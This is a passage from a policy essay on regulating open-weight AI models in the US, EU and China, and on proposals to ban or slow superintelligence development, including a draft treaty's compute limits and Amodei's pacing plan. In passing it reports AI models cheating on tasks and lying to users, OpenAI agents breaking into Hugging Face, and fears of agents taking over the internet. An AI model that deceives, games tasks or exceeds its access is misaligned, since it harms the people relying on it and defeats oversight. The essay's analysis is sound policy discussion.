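The percentages depend on which assumptions Commey allowed and are not the odds that a policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, the share for controlled access rises to 32.3%, almost level with the share for safeguarded open weights. The benefits of openness and the dangers of controlled systems influenced the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution did.

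In the main example, the best policy gives selected defenders exclusive access for 1.72 years, but it performs only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year limit set in Commey's model. A window that long also looks unrealistic after the summer of 2026, since most of it would protect nobody if a rival published an equivalent AI model after five months.

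Commey's work is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for choosing a policy. The letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and the others is right if many defenders would use the weights well and few opportunists would do much damage. Amodei's doubts are justified if the reverse is true, which could easily be the case for biology but not for cybersecurity. This is a reason to test models for each danger separately before release.

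### American policy on open weights

American law is strictest on models that people can't download. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule exempted published weights. That May, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. A government order could not have cut off access in this way to a model whose weights were already public.

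The White House's testing scheme has a similar gap. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported, citing American media, that the framework the White House showed companies on 4 August covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that submitting them is voluntary. Open-weight models may be covered later if they become capable enough. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework states that it doesn't restrict open models after their release.

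Little can be done about weights after release, so it makes sense not to regulate them then. It is much harder to defend exempting them from tests before release, when testing could still prevent harm. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls bans on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. Amodei's proposal is similar. Neither solves the problem of a foreign developer that refuses to take part.

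Chip controls act earlier, by making it harder to train a capable model. Amodei considers them the most efficient way to slow China's government, because Chinese industry can't yet make enough advanced chips. American policy on them has gone back and forth. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its near-automatic refusal to license sales of some fairly advanced chips to China with case-by-case review. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that in November the department issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that the rules restrict sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and require licences for five more countries. Such controls may delay the next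 Chinese model, but they don't affect weights that a laboratory has already trained and wants to publish.

By autumn the administration had backed away from a ban and was trying to make American models more competitive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, and Americans could still download its weights. This suggests that listing a company does not cut off American access to its models, contrary to Axios's description.

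The House committees published their joint report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, and that the committees caution American firms against doing so. The committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. A model could be harder to remove, since companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

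Companies that heed that warning will be less likely to depend on a Chinese supplier or run a model with hidden faults, but attackers have no reason to heed it. The committees also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote these models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Yet a criminal could strip the safeguards from American weights just as easily. The report treats freely available hacking ability as a threat when it comes from China, so it ought to explain how an equally capable American model would be any safer to publish.

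### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act allows open weights and exempts them from some of its requirements. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

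The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are public. This is close to the equal treatment that Amodei and Tech Policy Press ask for, though the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release.

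Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence also doesn't count as open source if it requires large users to negotiate separate commercial terms. Kimi K3's licence contains such conditions, so Moonshot probably couldn't claim the exemption even if its model fell below the threshold for systemic risk.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall order would work on a hosted service. If the weights had been published, it could make the developer take down its own copy, but it would not remove the thousands of copies people had already saved. The threat of a fine could still persuade a company with European customers to test its model properly before releasing it.

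China promotes open weights abroad while regulating AI services at home. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and its 2025 plan for global AI governance supports open-source communities across borders, particularly to help developing countries. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have duties on content, privacy and labelling. Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not cover research or internal company use.

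These controls cover services inside China, so Beijing has no more power than Washington over copies that foreigners have downloaded. They also reflect the government's priorities, since it worries more about a chatbot discussing forbidden politics with Chinese users than about a hacking model on a server in Seoul.

That may be changing. The House report mentions new licences that make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and says Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The committees see this as a trap, in which a cheap product becomes expensive once customers depend on it. Such restrictions could also make withholding more effective, because American companies that hold back a dangerous model would no longer expect a Chinese equivalent within months. If each government keeps its best models at home for its own reasons, the lag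 for everyone else could lengthen without any agreement on safety. But no promise would stop either government from publishing again whenever it saw an advantage.

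## Proposals to prohibit the development of superintelligence

Some researchers want the American and Chinese governments to agree that nobody anywhere should build superintelligence until scientists know how to do it safely, which goes much further than keeping their best models at home. The most detailed proposal would also stop research into better ways of training AI, some of which needs little more than mathematics and a few computers.

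### What counts as superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known call for a ban, covers systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That definition is clear enough for a petition, but treaty inspectors need a rule they can apply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors can't test for that either, so under the draft, anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

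The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely, to mean AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in September 2026 the president ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. The letter called for laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of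 deep learning.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, and within a year Google and Anthropic had models about as good as GPT-4. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm but did not slow development. The biologists of 1974 had paused for about as long as the letter's proposed pause, but they had common funders and little commercial competition.

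The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement sought a global ban, whereas the 2023 letter had sought a temporary pause.

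The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence, including those of five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists an unusual mix of supporters, including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A poll quoted in plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an online discussion of the text, found that 64% of people thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

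The heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign. Most of them gave no public reason, and not signing a petition is weak evidence of what someone thinks. Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, didn't sign because he considered such statements too vague to turn into policy. The statement gives no threshold for a broad scientific consensus and no method for measuring public support, and it names nobody to enforce the ban. This vagueness probably helped people as different as Bannon and Hinton to sign the same text.

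### Limits on computing power

Scher and colleagues tried to supply the missing details a few weeks later. They argue that developers can't reliably give an AI model particular goals, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights set during training, which nobody can fully interpret. Models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues think a similar failure in a superintelligent model would plausibly lead to human extinction. They point out that many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10%, and argue that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk.

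Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation goes into training a model.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 calculations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
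| Training a new model | Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting the limits too high far worse than setting them too low.

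Intelligence agencies and police would have to find the world's existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the data centres to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually do part of this monitoring.

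The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to make a secret training run impractically slow. Sixteen H100 chips working at half their maximum speed perform about 8 × 10^15 calculations a second. At that rate, a training run would take two weeks to reach the total computation at which monitoring starts and four years to reach the total at which the ban applies.

### Why the draft restricts research

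A compute limit weakens as researchers find better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes *C*₀ calculations to train today, an equally capable one will take

C(t) = *C*₀ / 3^*t*

after *t* years. A model that needs 10^24 calculations now would need only 10^22 after about four years and two months. By then anyone could train it without permission, and the 16 chips that would have taken four years could do it in two weeks. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that would be possible, and think it would be wrong anyway.

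Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Inspectors might get no warning of another such discovery. Researchers could also find a different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips, which would make the compute limits largely useless.

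The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have governments prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done prohibited research.

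The draft agreement departs further from open science than any limit on biology that governments have adopted or seriously considered, because it would restrict ideas as well as products. Someone could violate it by working out a better training method, even if nobody ever used the method to build a model. By contrast, American policy on pathogens leaves most computational work unrestricted, and the proposed ban on mirror life would still let chemists make mirror molecules.

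The draft would also reverse the open-by-default rule for larger training runs by forbidding any method not on the coalition's list. Inspectors would see developers' code and data under strict confidentiality, so government officials would do some of the checking that Merton expected fellow scientists to do.

Scher and colleagues hope to keep the prohibition narrow, though they concede that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". This seems unavoidable, because their definition of the methods behind leading models includes the choice of training data, how a program divides text into pieces and how it spreads work across chips. These are common topics at ordinary machine learning conferences. Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so university researchers would probably lose the most freedom to publish.

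Enforcement would also be harder than it was for recombinant DNA, because publishing a better algorithm does the harm directly, whereas publishing a paper on recombinant DNA didn't release the organism. Even a public list of forbidden topics could be an attention hazard, since a secret project could use it to see which ideas looked most promising.

### Whether a scientific consensus could form

Both the statement and the draft would allow superintelligence once experts agree that it can be safe. But experts can hardly agree on that if the relevant research is illegal. In the 1970s, biologists kept experimenting on the main laboratory strain of *E. coli* under the new rules, which helped them learn that it was safe.

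Scher and colleagues would stop research that makes general AI more capable but allow research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). Scientists could still study today's models, and the coalition could exempt safety evaluations from the limits, even those that use more than 10^24 calculations. The draft's suggested conditions for lifting the ban include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A globally monitored project would then develop the technology cautiously.

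Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a ban, but part of his argument supports the case for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers would still have plenty to study if development halted at today's level.

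The comparison with bacteria also suggests a limit to what researchers could learn. If they couldn't learn much about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may not learn enough about superintelligence from today's models. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Building superintelligence without a consensus wouldn't safely produce evidence about those problems either, so the ban isn't the cause of this difficulty.

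Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop the training of models on human ratings of their answers, which turned out to be a large part of what made chatbots useful. An official deciding whether to allow such research today would have a good case for allowing it and a good case for prohibiting it.

A consensus could probably form about systems slightly more capable than today's, especially if the coalition used its exemptions to increase capabilities in small steps. But both governments would have to consent to each step, and either could refuse because it was behind. A consensus about superintelligence would require a theory of alignment that doesn't exist yet. The ban could therefore last for decades, as Scher and colleagues expect it might. Such a long ban is easy to accept for mirror bacteria, which hardly anyone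 needs, but much harder to accept for AI.

### The benefits of AI that people would give up

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up some benefits and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The agreement would allow narrower systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools, but nobody knows how much of the medical progress Amodei hopes for depends on more capable general models.

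The disagreement is over how much a halt would reduce the risk of extinction and how long it would last, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths, or 20 million a year, and a halt would remove a 10% chance that it kills all 8 billion people now alive. The halt would save 800 million lives on average, so it could last 40 years before deaths from the delay outnumbered the lives saved. If it only reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, it could last four years.

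The share of deaths prevented is invented, and the calculation ignores future generations and every benefit except longer life. But it shows that a long halt is easy to justify if it removes most of a 10% risk and hard to justify if it removes very little, so the case for the ban depends heavily on how well it would work.

### Enforcement, cheating and power

AI chips are fairly easy to detect but algorithms are not, so much of the forbidden work could be hidden. Amodei's strongest objection to stopping is that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A state that secretly continued its project, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, could gain a permanent advantage over rivals that stopped.

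Scher and colleagues agree that one country's restraint is nearly useless. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together without trying to bind others, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft therefore lets each country verify the other's compliance independently. It also provides for sanctions and, if those fail, unspecified ways to disrupt a forbidden project.

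The agreement would have to work better than any earlier ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still got the bomb. If Scher and colleagues are right, a single such failure with superintelligence could be fatal. The draft also leaves existing chips in use, so a government that openly abandoned the agreement could quickly start building superintelligence. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries a decade or more to respond, but would also end most of the AI uses the draft tries to protect.

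Even an imperfect agreement could slow a state's secret project by depriving it of chips, researchers and published ideas. The delay would be worthwhile if the extra time went into solving alignment. It would help less if the cheating state cared less about safety than the companies that had stopped.

Enforcement would also give the United States and China a great deal of power. They would be the only initial members of the council that ran the agreement, and each could veto any change. Other countries could join later only if both agreed. The draft would require large computing facilities to be monitored and governments to keep track of scientists, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers.

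Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That danger is serious, and a halt would prevent it while in force. But the danger doesn't make the council safe, because people could object to both arrangements. The reply would be stronger if the treaty included the safeguards that Scher and colleagues only mention, such as narrow legal powers and public reporting.

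### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing AI development as an alternative to halting it. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

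Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side could verify. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

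| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they refused |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Once scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
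| Draft agreement, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 calculations, and research towards superintelligence | Once the danger has passed, possibly after decades | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Nothing permanently, but progress would slow | Work would continue throughout | Evaluators inside companies, and later governments |

Amodei (2026) went further that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better ones. But he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because of its benefits, the danger from authoritarian states and his belief that people can build it safely. He added that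 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

That belief is his main disagreement with Scher and colleagues. They think even a five-year pause might be too short, and they doubt that companies can safely hand alignment research to AI systems, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and those that can may not be trustworthy. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, but if alignment is hard, an extra year or two could easily run out before researchers solve it.

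Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI companies shouldn't set the pace of development themselves. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower one. Altman and Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, responded favourably to the essay. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suits whoever is ahead. This supports Karpf's view, and Amodei partly concedes the point in his November essay by asking for laws.

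A slower pace would be easier to reverse than a treaty, and it would do less damage to open science, because scientists could keep working on better algorithms. But unless the speed limits also covered new methods, developers outside the agreement could use published ideas to catch up with the companies that had slowed down, which is the problem that worried Scher and colleagues. The unilateralist's curse would apply to these developers too.

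### What governments had done by December 2026

No government with a leading AI industry had adopted a prohibition, or even a binding slowdown. The main result of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September was an agreement to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It was unclear what kind of incident would qualify. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives essentially the same account from the Chinese side, but calls the technology "AI" rather than "super intelligence".

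President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Four days after the visit, he announced an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu describes a one-page document under which the companies should have "four layers of controls and auditing", with checks by outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

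Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging ways to test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it involved no commitment to slow development. The meeting produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up the two leaders' public positions, but Xi's call for cooperation doesn't include an offer to stop development.

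Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their proposed agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The dialogue and the incident channel would fit the first stage. But they are just as useful to governments that intend to keep racing and only want to avoid an accident or war, so they are weak evidence that a prohibition is coming. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

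### Faster progress and the time left for a treaty

In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose middle estimates for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. By September 2026 Amodei thought AI systems at Anthropic and other companies were already starting to build their successors. In November Amodei added that AI was overtaking people in one field after another.

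Helping with research is well short of automating it, so the earlier estimates may still prove right. But if progress is as fast as Amodei thinks, governments have much less time than arms control usually takes. Countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it took another four years to come into force. A complete system for tracking chips and researchers would be very unlikely to be ready within a year. In that time, the American and Chinese governments could at most order the few companies with the largest data centres to stop, and then work out how to verify that they had.

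The technical plan may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought their draft would have been sufficient in 2025, but warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would need to control the running of models as well as their training. Interviewing human researchers would reveal less if AI systems were making the discoveries.

Open-weight models make it even harder to control how AI is used. Running Kimi K3 would almost certainly take more chips than the draft allows to go unmonitored, so inspectors could watch the largest installations. But they couldn't recall the weights, and smaller models need fewer chips, which might keep them under the limit.

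Faster AI progress makes a limit on development more urgent, but it also makes a carefully verified limit less likely. It weakens the argument for waiting until the danger is obvious, because governments could have only months between clear evidence and the arrival of systems they can't control. If the danger proves more distant, an early halt would have delayed AI's benefits by some years. A temporary halt on the largest training runs, with a fixed date for reconsidering it, would limit that delay and could start much sooner than a permanent ban on research. It would still require the US and Chinese governments to agree to stop, and neither has offered to.
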